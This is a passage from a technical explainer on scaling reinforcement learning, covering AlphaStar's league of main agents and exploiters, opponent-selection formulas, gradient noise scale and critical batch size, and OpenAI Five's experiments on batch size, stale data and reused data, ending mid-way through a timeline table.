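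The remaining change was a new rule called the upgoing policy update, or UPGO. It credits an action with what followed, but only for as long as the agent kept playing at least as well as expected. Leaving out the plan z, the return it uses is

G(t) = r(t) + G(t+1), if the next action was at least as good as expected

G(t) = r(t) + V(s(t+1)), otherwise

where r is the reward and V the value estimate. The update then makes the action more or less likely according to G(t) − V(s(t)), again with a V-trace-style weight.

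Suppose the agent is in an even position, with a value of 0. It makes a good move, which raises the value to 0.1, and another, which raises it to 0.3. Then it blunders, and the value falls to −0.2. Judged by the position after the blunder, the first move scores −0.2. UPGO stops at the position just before the blunder and scores the move +0.3. The agent can then learn from its good early moves even though it later spoiled the game, which is useful when a plan like the one with Banshees needs many correct steps in a row.

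DeepMind's reuse of data is compatible with OpenAI's finding that reuse slowed learning, because the projects used different learning algorithms and AlphaStar's had extra corrections for older data.

### Three kinds of agent

The twelve agents and all their frozen copies formed a league, which was meant to prevent the cycling that can occur in ordinary self-play. A known remedy is fictitious self-play, in which an agent plays opponents chosen at random from all past versions. In simple two-player games, the resulting mixture of strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat on average. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

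Some strategies are easier to improve than others. An agent that starts with several human strategies soon concentrates on the one that improves fastest. It then gets less practice with the others, which makes them look even weaker. If all its opponents develop in the same way, none of them will exploit the gaps in its play. DeepMind therefore added agents trained to find those gaps, even if their own play was too specialised to beat other opponents. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

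**Main agents** train to beat every agent in the league. They play 35% of their games against current main agents, including themselves, and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters they have trouble beating. If no such opponents exist, these games become ordinary self-play. A main agent adds a copy of itself to the league every 2 billion timesteps and is never reset.

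**Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agents. If a main exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its games, it plays some of them against older copies of the main agents, because an agent that loses every game learns little. A frozen copy of it joins the league once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion timesteps at the latest. The exploiter then resets to the imitation policy and looks for a new weakness.

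**League exploiters** look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. They play against all past members, and main exploiters do not target them. A league exploiter adds a copy of itself to the league when it wins more than 70% of its games against every member, or after 2 billion timesteps. Each time, there is a 25% chance that it returns to the imitation policy.

Han and colleagues calculated that a main exploiter restarted about once a day and a league exploiter about every two days. A main exploiter collected at most about 23 or 47 years of play in 4 billion timesteps, depending on how one counts reused data. Only the three main agents accumulated the full 1,100 or 2,200 years without restarting.

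The resets worked because the imitation policy was a good starting point. Han and colleagues point out that the league exploiters kept getting stronger over the 44 days despite frequent resets, which means they could catch up with much of the league in a single period. The resets also depended on fast data collection. With Tencent's smaller system, a period of the same number of timesteps would have taken more than ten days, and when the researchers shortened it, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent.

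The January version had a looser design, in which new agents branched off from existing ones and had individual goals, such as beating a particular rival or building more of a certain unit.

### How the league chose opponents

To select opponents among past members, DeepMind used a method it called prioritized fictitious self-play. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the probability of playing that opponent is

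P(opponent) = f(x) / (sum of f(x) over all candidates)

The usual choice for f was (1 − x)^p, which favors the opponents that are hardest to beat, and more strongly as p increases. The alternative, x(1 − x), favors opponents of similar strength. DeepMind used it for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

Suppose an agent has three possible opponents and beats them in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an independent re-implementation of the league, uses p = 2, which gives weights of 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.9² = 0.81. These add up to 1.07, so the agent plays the hardest opponent in 0.81 / 1.07, or 76%, of its games. The table compares the different rules.

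| Rule | Opponent it beats 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 1 | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| (1 − x)^p with p = 2 | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero under either formula, so the agent stops playing it. If the agent later starts losing to that opponent, x falls and the agent plays it again.

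The effect grows with the size of the league. For example, an agent might beat 880 past members in 95% of games and another 20 in half. If it faced all 900 with equal probability, only about 2% of its games would be against the 20 difficult opponents. Weighting opponents by (1 − x)² would raise that share to about 69%.

OpenAI Five also favored useful opponents among its past versions, but these were all versions of one agent. AlphaStar's candidates included exploiters trained specifically to beat the main agents. Exploiters like these were rare in the league, so an agent that chose opponents at random would seldom meet them and could do well on average without learning to beat them.

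The formula needed an up-to-date win rate for every possible pairing. Twelve learning agents and almost 900 frozen copies made more than 10,000 pairings, and their win rates all changed as the agents learned. A central coordinator kept estimates of these rates and used them to assign matches. About 6,000 evaluation tasks on ordinary processors played additional games only to improve the estimates.

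### Where the matches went

Each of the twelve agents had its own 16,000 matches, so the make-up of the league determined how DeepMind spent its computing power:

| Learning agent | Opponent | Matches at once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Current main agents | 16,800 | 8.75% |
| Main agents | Past members of the league | 24,000 | 12.5% |
| Main agents | Forgotten opponents and strong exploiters | 7,200 | 3.75% |
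| Main exploiters | Current or past main agents | 48,000 | 25% |
| League exploiters | Past members of the league | 96,000 | 50% |

These numbers follow from the league's rules, and the actual numbers would have varied. For example, if a main agent had no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, the 7,200 matches would have gone to self-play. Even then, self-play between current main agents would have made up 12.5% of all matches, compared with 80% in OpenAI Five.

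Half of the matches trained league exploiters, which never played against people. Vinyals and colleagues measured a benefit from including them, but Han and colleagues suspected that the main agents would have done about as well if they had played the same number of games against their own past versions. Han and colleagues did not test this directly, but they left league exploiters out of their own system.

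A match between two learning agents could train both. In AlphaStar, only the agent that had requested the match learned from it, according to *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*, a forum post by a programmer who re-implemented the league. When the programmer let both sides learn, the main agent played too many games against weak exploiters and picked up habits that worked against them but left it vulnerable to stronger opponents. Results improved after the programmer discarded the opponent's data. This is one person's experience with a different game, but it illustrates why more data can make an agent worse if it comes from poorly chosen matches.

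Adding an agent to the league therefore left the existing agents' batches the same size, whereas adding rollout machines and optimizers to OpenAI Five let the same policy learn from more games and larger batches. A main agent in the league learned directly from its own 16,000 parallel matches, and the other 176,000 affected it only by training its opponents.

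## What theory predicts about larger batches of experience

Adding machines to OpenAI Five increased the amount of play used in each update of a single policy. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) presents a theory of how much this can help, which OpenAI's Dota team tested on its own agents. The theory applies to any neural network that learns from batches of data, including image classifiers and language models.

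Each timestep of play in a batch gives a slightly different direction for changing the network's parameters. The average over all possible timesteps is the true gradient, and the average over one batch is an estimate of it. In a very small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each update almost twice as useful. Two very large batches would give nearly the same update, so doubling a batch of that size adds computation but barely improves the update.

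The gradient noise scale shows roughly where one situation gives way to the other. In its simple form it is

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

where |G| is the length of the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the variance of the single-example gradients, added up over all parameters. Suppose the noise in one timestep's gradient is typically 1,000 times as long as the true gradient. The noise scale is then 1,000², or one million. In a batch of one million timesteps, averaging cuts the noise to a thousandth, which makes it as large as the signal. A fuller definition also accounts for how sharply the objective curves in each direction, but it is harder to measure.

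### Fewer steps or less data

If the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, suits the batch size B, the theory gives

progress per update = (largest possible progress) / (1 + B_noise / B)

Let S be the number of updates, or steps, that training needs to reach a given skill, and E the number of examples. S_min is the number of steps with unlimited batches, and E_min is the number of examples with very small ones. Then

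S / S_min = 1 + B_noise / B

E / E_min = 1 + B / B_noise

and therefore

(S / S_min − 1)(E / E_min − 1) = 1

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the noise scale | 5 | 1.25 |
| Equal to the noise scale | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times the noise scale | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 times the noise scale | 1.06 | 17 |

The number of training steps represents time, and the number of examples processed represents cost, if there are enough machines to keep the time per step constant. Quadrupling the batch size from the noise scale cuts training time by 37.5% and multiplies the cost by 2.5. Quadrupling it again cuts the remaining time by only 15% and multiplies the cost by a further 3.4.

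The critical batch size is E_min / S_min, where E_min is the minimum number of training examples needed to reach a given performance and S_min is the minimum number of training steps. At that batch size, training needs twice the minimum of each. Finding the critical batch size directly takes many training runs at different batch sizes, but the noise scale can be measured in one run, and the theory predicts that the two are about equal.

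### Measurements in Dota 2 and simpler tasks

McCandlish and colleagues tested this by training networks at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and recording how many steps and examples they needed to reach various levels of performance. The table gives averages over training, measured in images for the first two tasks and in observations for the games.

| Task | Critical batch size | Noise scale |
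|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 200 | 900 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Seven Atari games | 400 to 8,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Dota 2, one-on-one | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five-on-five | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 |

The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. It was too high for Atari and ten times too low for one-on-one Dota 2, and the researchers could not explain these differences. They could not afford the necessary runs for the five-player game. Their estimate for that game, over 8 million, is based on the batch size the Dota team was using, which they assumed was still efficient.

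OpenAI Five's largest batches held 2.9 million timesteps, or 14.7 million observations if each of the five heroes counts separately. Both figures are below the measured noise scale of 24 million. By the formula, a run at this batch size would need 1.1 times the minimum data by the first count or 1.6 times by the second, so little of the experience would be wasted. It would also need about 9 or 2.6 times the minimum number of steps, so unlimited extra machines could have sped it up by at most that factor. These figures are rough, given the tenfold error for the one-on-one game.

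### Why harder games can use more parallel play

The noise scale usually grew at least tenfold during training. In five-on-five Dota 2 it started at about 100,000, and its average over the run was more than 200 times that. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) explains that a network first learns the obvious features of a task, which appear in almost every example. A new Dota 2 agent can learn from nearly any match that dying is bad. A strong agent's remaining mistakes may occur only with certain heroes and items in certain positions, so it needs many different matches to find them.

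The noise scale also depends on the learning rate and batch size, so its growth is not purely a sign of skill. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 midway through training, the noise scale rose 16-fold, and it fell back when they restored the old settings. This happens because a network that takes smaller steps settles closer to an optimum, where the true gradient is weaker.

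A growing noise scale suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them later. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that this would save only about 4% for one image classifier, although measured savings were sometimes larger. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning by measuring the noise scale during training and resizing the batch to match.

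Long games add noise because many actions share the credit for one result. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, using two simulated control tasks with a reward only at the end. They used GRPO, which has no value estimate and compares several attempts from the same starting point. When they lengthened the episodes from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 episodes in one task and from 13 to 533 in the other. Each episode was also 40 times longer, so the noise scale measured in timesteps grew more than a thousandfold.

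McCandlish and colleagues noticed that Dota 2 had a noise scale about a thousand times that of Atari but needed far fewer than a thousand times as many training steps. They suggested that much of the extra computation for harder tasks could run in parallel. If so, a harder game mostly needs more matches played at once and, to a lesser extent, more training steps.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, provide some support for this. They trained agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, using A2C, a synchronous variant of A3C, and varied the batch size through the number of parallel games. The best batch size grew with the computing budget to the power of 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax. Together with their results on network size, this means that a budget 100 times larger calls for about 13 or 14 times as much experience.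 In Starpilot, the best batch becomes 6 times larger and the number of updates only doubles. In Craftax, the batch grows 3.3 times and the number of updates 4.2 times, so much of the extra experience has to be collected sequentially, over more updates.

### A moving objective

McCandlish and colleagues concede that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". One is that the objective stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, the data changes whenever the policy does, and in self-play the opponent changes too. *GameSmith* (2026) explains that the two sides' results in a zero-sum game always average to zero, so that average cannot serve as an objective. Training instead maximizes the result against a frozen copy of the current policy, and each update replaces that copy.

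The noise scale still makes sense for a single update, because the opponent is fixed while the gradient is calculated. But the formula for a whole run assumes that runs with small and large batches pass through the same stages at different speeds, and in self-play they may meet different opponents and learn different strategies. A more accurate update against the current opponent may not be progress if strategies beat one another in a cycle. Still, McCandlish and colleagues measured a critical batch size for one-on-one Dota 2, with agents that reached the level of top professionals, so the trade-off can hold at least roughly in self-play.

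### Learning rates

The theory also assumes that the learning rate is well chosen for each batch size. A larger batch gives a more reliable direction, which allows a longer step, and much of the benefit is lost without that longer step. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this effect in a language model learning to solve mathematics problems. When they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, the model needed about the same number of answers to reach a target score with batches from 1,024 to 8,192 answers, but 60% more at 16,384. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, it needed 67% more. OpenAI did not retune learning rates in its batch-size tests for Dota 2, which may partly explain why the speedup was less than proportional.

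Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Clocks* that under the square-root rule, a large batch covers the same distance in fewer, longer steps, and long steps lose more progress where the objective curves. In their experiments with language models, the critical batch size fell from about 9,000 answers to about 2,000 as the base learning rate rose tenfold, and both values were far below the noise scale. A team that sets learning rates by rule instead of tuning them can therefore reach diminishing returns at much smaller batch sizes than the noise scale suggests.

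Gradient noise also predicts useful batch sizes less well for some kinds of learning. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), a study of language-model training, argues that estimating the critical batch size from gradient noise depends on several strong assumptions, and recommends measuring it more directly. In value-based reinforcement learning, which learns to predict how good each action is, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the critical batch size estimated from gradient noise and the batch size that worked best. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both used policy gradients, so this result does not apply to them directly.

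### Correlated timesteps and biased estimates

The formula also assumes that examples are independent, but successive timesteps of a game are not. OpenAI Five's largest batches consisted of 184,320 stretches of 16 consecutive timesteps, or about one stretch for every match running at the time. If the gradients of any two timesteps in a stretch had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average would be 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5 times higher than for independent timesteps. The average over the batch of 2.9 million timesteps would then be as noisy as an average over about 350,000 independent ones.

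Spreading a batch over more games therefore has an advantage that the formula leaves out. The formula predicts that a larger batch can at best match a smaller one for the same amount of data. Yet *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) found that agents in a maze task generally did better with more parallel copies of the environment, although the total timesteps were the same and the network received fewer updates. Less correlated batches are a likely reason, but the larger batches may also have suited the learning rate better.

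Averaging also cannot correct an error that all the examples share. A value estimate makes the gradient less noisy, but if the estimate is wrong, the average gradient points in a slightly wrong direction. Wei and colleagues express the expected agreement between a batch's gradient and the true one as

agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν / B)

where 1 would be perfect agreement, ν is the noise scale and c is the agreement that remains after all the noise has averaged out. At B = ν the agreement is 71% of c, at four times that size it is 89%, and no batch can raise it above c.

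PPO, which uses a value estimate, usually did better than GRPO with small batches, but GRPO tended to catch up as batches grew. In the simpler control task, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value estimate at 256 episodes per batch when episodes lasted 25 actions, and at 65,536 when they lasted 200. OpenAI Five also relied heavily on its value estimate, because its advantage calculation gave little weight to anything more than a few seconds ahead. Larger batches could not remove the bias this introduced into each update, although they may have helped the network learn better value estimates.

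### The length of a game

Adding machines increases the number of games played at once but does not shorten any single game. OpenAI ran Dota 2 at half speed, so an average game took about 90 minutes, and only about 2,900 games could be played one after another in 180 days of training. AlphaStar's games were much shorter, so roughly 3,700 or 7,300 could be played in sequence in its 44 days, depending on the estimate of how fast they ran.

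Waiting for complete games would have limited OpenAI Five to about 2,900 updates, compared with the seven million it made by learning from unfinished ones. But learning from unfinished games meant relying on a value estimate to predict how the rest of each game would go. When a new opening changed what happened an hour later, the network could learn about the change only after some matches had reached that point.

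### Reaching a level and raising it

S and E both measure the effort needed to reach a chosen level of skill. The formula gives a finite answer for every batch size, so an agent trained with small batches should reach that level too, only later. If training time is fixed, larger batches can still produce a stronger agent, because the agent gets further along the same learning curve.

McCandlish and colleagues describe a simple model that bears on the plateau. In this model, a network near its optimum keeps bouncing around that point, at a distance that depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. A larger batch at the same learning rate brings the network closer and so raises its final performance. Lowering the learning rate at the original batch size does the same, so the improvement doesn't require more parallel data.

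Some later results do link larger batches to a higher plateau. Wei and colleagues cite ScaleRL, a study of language models in which training with larger batches was slower at first but levelled off at higher performance. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) trace some plateaus in PPO to policy updates that are too large given the noise in the data. Running more games in parallel can reduce this problem.

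## OpenAI's experiments on batch size, stale data and reused data

OpenAI tested how the amount and freshness of experience affected learning in small training runs on the five-player game. In each test, Berner and colleagues changed one setting, such as the batch size or the age of the data, and compared how quickly the agents improved. Full-sized runs took months and cost too much to repeat with different settings, so the tests covered only about the first week of training and used an eighth of the scale of Rerun. Rerun was a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019 with the final version of its code.

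### How OpenAI measured speed

The baseline run used 64 GPUs for learning, 64 for choosing actions and 6,400 CPUs for running games. Its batch size was 122,880 timesteps.

About every two hours, a separate group of computers rated the newest version of the agent by having it play 750 games against opponents from a pool of 83 reference agents. The pool's TrueSkill ratings ranged from 0 to 254, and the version that beat OG was rated 254. On this scale, an agent rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games.

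OpenAI then calculated how much faster or slower each test run reached a rating T, using thresholds of 100, 125, 150 and 175:

speedup(T) = (versions the baseline needs to reach T) / (versions the test run needs to reach T)

If the baseline needed 4,000 versions to reach 150 and another run needed 2,000, the speedup would be 2. This measure counts published versions of the policy, not hours, but it should roughly follow elapsed time because every version stood for 32 gradient steps and each GPU handled the same number of samples per step.

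OpenAI ran the baseline four times and every other setting once. The ratings of the baseline runs typically differed by about 2 points, a gap at which the higher-rated agent wins about 58% of games. To estimate the uncertainty of a speedup, Berner and colleagues assumed that results at the other settings would vary as much as the baseline's did.

Single runs can mislead by more than that. In another test from the same series, an agent that trained with only five heroes did far worse than the others for its first 4,000 versions. It should have learned quickly, because the rating games also used only those five heroes. Berner and colleagues suspect that this run was unstable, but they did not investigate it in detail. Small differences between runs are therefore weak evidence, and even a large one could be due to chance.

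### Larger batches

OpenAI tried six batch sizes, each double the last, from 61,440 to 1,966,080 timesteps. Each optimizer GPU's memory was already full, so larger batches needed more GPUs, from 32 for the smallest to 1,024 for the largest. OpenAI increased the number of machines playing games in the same proportion, so the larger batches contained more play rather than more copies of the same play.

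Larger batches sped up training throughout this range, but less than proportionally. With a batch of 983,040 timesteps, eight times the baseline, the agent reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. It needed about 40% as many updates, but each used eight times as much data, so the total data rose by a factor of about 3.2. OpenAI had hoped for an eightfold speedup, which would have shortened training without requiring more data.

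The noise-scale formula gives a rough idea of how much further larger batches could have helped. If N is the noise scale, the measured speedup implies

(1 + N / 122,880) / (1 + N / 983,040) = 2.5

which gives a noise scale of about 270,000 timesteps. The baseline's batch was less than half that size, and the larger batch was almost four times that size. With an unlimited batch, the speedup over the baseline would be 1 + 270,000 / 122,880, or about 3.2. (It is a coincidence that this matches the 3.2-fold increase in data.)

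The table gives the formula's predictions at this noise scale for the six batch sizes OpenAI tried. Only the speedup of 2.5 is a measurement.

| Batch size (timesteps) | Speedup over the baseline | Total data, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 61,440 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 122,880 | 1 | 1 |
| 245,760 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 491,520 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 983,040 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,966,080 | 2.8 | 5.7 |

By this estimate, doubling the batch from 983,040 to 1,966,080 timesteps would save only about a tenth of the remaining training time and use almost 80% more computation. Even at this early stage, OpenAI was already close to the limit of how much it could speed up training by adding machines.

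The estimate fits fairly well with the 100,000 that McCandlish and colleagues measured at the start of training, since an agent rated 175 is somewhat past that point. However, the estimate comes from comparing only two batch sizes, and the formula assumes a well-chosen learning rate for each, while OpenAI used the same learning rate for all six batch sizes.

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) recommends raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size when using Adam, the method OpenAI Five used to update its parameters from gradients. Under this rule, a batch eight times as large would need a learning rate about 2.8 times as high. The right increase here was probably smaller, because the rule applies only to batches well below the noise scale, and McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate stops rising at larger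 sizes. Still, the steps used with the largest batches may have been smaller than necessary, and if so, the true limit was higher than 3.2.

### Why the batch-size result may not hold later in training

Berner and colleagues call their results inconclusive for most of the run, because a rating of 175 is still early in training. The version that beat the world champions was rated 79 points higher. An agent that beats another in 80% of games is rated 8.3 points higher, so covering that gap would take more than nine such steps.

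Within the tests, the benefit of larger batches was greater at a rating of 175 than at 100, as the theory predicts if the noise scale rises during training. McCandlish and colleagues observed the same trend in one-on-one Dota 2, where they did tune the learning rate for each batch size. The critical batch size there rose from about 50,000 observations early in training to an average of 3 million.

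The noise scale for the five-player game averaged 24 million over training. If that number is right, the formula gives a very different result for the same eightfold increase in batch size:

(1 + 24,000,000 / 122,880) / (1 + 24,000,000 / 983,040) ≈ 7.7

This is close to perfect scaling. Training with a batch eight times as large would then reach a given rating almost eight times as fast, using only slightly more data in total.

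The difference affects estimates of how much time OpenAI saved with its large batches. Rerun used 983,040 timesteps per batch and took two months to surpass OpenAI Five. With the baseline's smaller batch, the same training would have taken five months at a speedup of 2.5, or about 15 months at a speedup of 7.7 throughout. Berner and colleagues expected it to take longer than five months, since the speedup seemed to increase with skill. The tests cannot narrow this range because they stopped before the part of training that takes the most time.

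### Older data

In the ideal case Berner and colleagues describe, all training data comes from the current policy, the optimizers use each piece exactly once, and no two pieces come from the same game. They expected to lose little by relaxing these conditions, because their batches were enormous and each update changed the policy only slightly, but the tests showed that they could lose a lot.

To test the effect of the data's age, OpenAI added a queue to each rollout machine. The machine put every new recording at the back and sent the one at the front to the optimizers. A queue of eight recordings made the data about eight versions older. OpenAI tried queues of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 recordings and compared them with the baseline, which had no queue.

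Learning slowed significantly at a delay of about eight versions. At the main run's average pace, eight versions took less than ten minutes of a run that lasted months, but they included 256 gradient steps, enough for a policy to change a lot. This helps explain why sending only complete games had worked so badly early in the project.

Part of the problem comes from PPO, the learning algorithm, rather than from old data itself. Hilton and colleagues, who also worked at OpenAI, point out that PPO uses an old version of the policy both to correct for a different policy having chosen the actions and to limit how far each round of updates can move the current policy. The same old version can serve both purposes when the data is fresh. With stale data, PPO can use either the version that played the game or a more recent one, and both choices cause problems.

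Suppose the version that played the game chose a good action with probability 0.20, a recent version would choose it with probability 0.30, and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.33. If PPO compares the current policy with the version that played, the ratio is 0.33 / 0.20 = 1.65, far outside the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2. PPO therefore stops reinforcing the action, even though the policy has changed little since the recent version. If PPO instead compares the current policy with the recent version, the ratio is 1.1 and learning continues. But this treats the data as if the recent version had produced it, which makes the gradient wrong on average.

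Hilton and colleagues separated the two purposes with a version of PPO that applies the band to the ratio of 1.1, then multiplies the result by 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 to correct for the older policy. They tested it on 16 simple video games with artificially delayed data. Even a short delay made both ordinary versions of PPO perform worse. The modified version's performance fell little until the data was about eight rounds of collection old, or more than 500,000 timesteps.

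Those games were much simpler than Dota 2, and nobody repeated OpenAI's staleness test with the modified algorithm. Still, the finding suggests that OpenAI Five needed fresh data partly because of how PPO handles old data. A different algorithm might have worked with a slower connection between the machines running the games and those training the model.

### Reused data

OpenAI tested sample reuse by changing how much data the optimizers received. It kept the same 64 optimizer GPUs and cut the number of rollout CPUs and forward-pass GPUs to a half, a quarter or an eighth. The optimizers kept working at the same pace, so they used each piece of data more often. In another run, OpenAI doubled the number of machines playing games, which produced more data than the optimizers could use. Measured reuse ranged from 0.57 to 6.3, compared with targets of 0.5 to 8.

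Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. With an eighth of the rollout machines, the agent appeared to stop improving at a rating below 75, well below the hand-written bot's 105.

If a run with a reuse of 2 needs twice as many versions to reach the baseline's rating, it has collected just as much new play as the baseline. The agent gained nothing from seeing the data again, and the optimizers did twice as much work. At a reuse of 3 and the same slowdown, it would have needed two-thirds as much new play, a modest saving. Berner and colleagues conclude that their method could not usefully learn from the same experience for more than a couple of gradient steps, and they call this a sign of its poor sample efficiency.

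The test reduced the variety of the data as well as changing how many times the optimizers used it because, as Berner and colleagues note, fewer rollout machines meant fewer games at once. In the baseline, a batch contained 7,680 short stretches of play, or about one per game if each CPU ran one or two games. With an eighth of the CPUs, a batch contained about five to ten stretches per game, and many of them would have been similar.

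Fewer rollout machines also made the data older. At a reuse of 1, new samples could replace an optimizer GPU's whole buffer in about 34 steps, or roughly one version. At a reuse of 8, replacing the buffer took more than eight versions, and a delay that long had slowed learning in the staleness test. The table shows how these effects varied together, assuming that new samples replaced the oldest ones and that the optimizers drew samples at random.

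| Rollout CPUs | Target reuse | Share of training data already used before | Versions needed to replace the stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,800 | 0.5 | 21% | 0.5 |
| 6,400 (baseline) | 1 | 37% | 1.1 |
| 3,200 | 2 | 57% | 2.1 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 75% | 4.3 |
| 800 | 8 | 87% | 8.5 |

The slowdown therefore combines the effects of repetition, less variety and older data. The batch-size test can roughly separate them, because its smallest run also had half as many games as the baseline but kept reuse at about 1. By the formula, that run would need about 1.7 times as many versions as the baseline, compared with about twice as many for the run that used its data twice. Most of the slowdown would then come from having less new play. A team with only 3,200 CPUs would therefore have learned about as fast with 32 optimizer GPUs as with 64.

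The run with twice as many rollout machines did slightly better than all the others after about 5,000 versions, although its optimizers left much of the data unused. Because the optimizers pick samples at random, they use some several times and others not at all, even at an average reuse of 1. As the table shows, about 37% of the training data would then be repeats. Doubling the supply reduces this to about 21% and makes it less likely that two samples come from nearly the same moment of a game.

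This improvement was small and required twice as many machines for playing games and choosing actions. Extra machines were more worthwhile when they corrected a shortage of data. Berner and colleagues advise adding rollout machines whenever the optimizers are reusing data, since CPUs are often cheaper and easier to add than GPUs.

OpenAI's result applies to PPO with OpenAI's settings, so it does not show that reusing data is always harmful. Later results vary. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) found that a single pass over the data was close to optimal for training a policy, while *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) found that keeping data from several rounds could improve final performance.

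### Playing and learning at the same time

OpenAI compared its asynchronous baseline with a synchronous run, which would seem the safest design given how much fresh data matters. The two runs learned about equally well per version, but the baseline was nearly three times as fast in wall-clock time.

The gain came from keeping the machines busy. In the synchronous run, the optimizers had to wait while the rollout machines played, so they published only about a third as many versions in the same time.

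The equal progress per version shows that fresher data helps only up to a point. Reducing staleness from about one version to none made no visible difference, but increasing it from one version to eight slowed training significantly. OpenAI's target of between 0 and 1 was therefore strict enough to avoid most of the harm while letting the machines work without waiting for each other.

The synchronous run also avoided repeated samples. Doing so helped a little in the run with twice as many rollout machines, but only after about 5,000 versions, and the synchronous comparison covered only about 4,000.

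Berner and colleagues conclude from the tests on old and reused data that "high quality data matters even more than compute consumed". The tests support this for early training with PPO. They also show that data quality and computing power are hard to separate at this scale, because OpenAI kept its data fresh and varied mostly by running games on a large number of machines.

### Speed and final strength

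All these tests measured how quickly an agent reached a modest level of skill. They are good evidence that a large supply of fresh play speeds up early learning, but OpenAI never trained small and large systems until both stopped improving.

The run with an eighth of the rollout machines comes closest to such a test, because it seemed to level off. But it is weak evidence that fewer parallel games lower the final level, since its optimizers still ran at full speed on too little data. A fairer comparison would also have cut the optimizers to an eighth, leaving eight GPUs and a batch of 15,360 timesteps. By the noise-scale formula, that system would still reach the baseline's rating, but it would need about six times as many versions. OpenAI did not test a batch that small.

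A full test was impractical. By the estimates above, a system the size of the baseline would have needed 5 to 15 months to match Rerun, and longer to show where it stopped improving. OpenAI would also have had to tune the learning rate for each system, since a lower rate can raise the plateau just as a larger batch can.

Researchers later made this kind of comparison in simpler games. Hilton and colleagues reached nearly the same final scores with one copy of the game as with 256 after adjusting other settings. But Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* that collecting more data for each round of updates could raise final performance.

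## Ten months of OpenAI Five compared with a two-month retraining

OpenAI could not afford to repeat its batch-size and data tests at full scale, but it did train two full-sized agents. OpenAI Five trained over ten months while the team kept changing the code, and Rerun trained for two months on the finished code. Comparing them helps separate the effect of more experience from that of a better system.

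### From two defeats to the victory over OG

In August 2018, after about 10,000 years of self-play, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship. In April 2019, after about 45,000 years, it beat OG. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to "8x more training compute". Most of the project's computing power was already going to this agent in August 2018, so OpenAI could increase total compute only by training for longer.

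Experience grew by a factor of 4.5, less than compute did. If the total of 800 petaflop/s-days was eight times the August figure, the August agent had used about 100, and OpenAI used about 10 petaflop/s-days per thousand years of play before The International and about 20 afterwards. A larger network probably explains most of this increase. Three days after the second defeat, OpenAI doubled the network's LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units. Because every unit connects to every other, the number of parameters more than tripled, from 44 million to 157 million.

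The August figure is uncertain. OpenAI first estimated that the version of 5 August 2018 had used 190 petaflop/s-days, according to a copy of the announcement in a forum post by the writer gwern. OpenAI lowered the estimate to 35 on 14 April 2019, the day after the match against OG, citing a more rigorous analysis. By the original estimate, the April agent had used only about four times as much compute as the August version.

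The number of updates grew even less than experience did. The dates that Berner and colleagues give for changes to the system imply about 88,000 published versions of the policy by The International and just over 220,000 by the OG match, or 2.5 times as many.

| Date | Policy version | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2018 | 1 | Training starts with 43 million parameters |
| 17 August | 81,821 | Update to Dota 2 version 7.19 |
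| 18 August | 84,432 | Switch to one courier per team |
| 22–23 August | about 88,000 (estimate) | Two defeats at The International |
| 26 August | 91,471 | Larger LSTM, 157 million parameters |
| 27 September | 123,821 | Support for more heroes |
| October to early December | 130,921 to 193,701 | New items and observations |
| 14 December | 196,800 | Policy takes control of buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game for gold |
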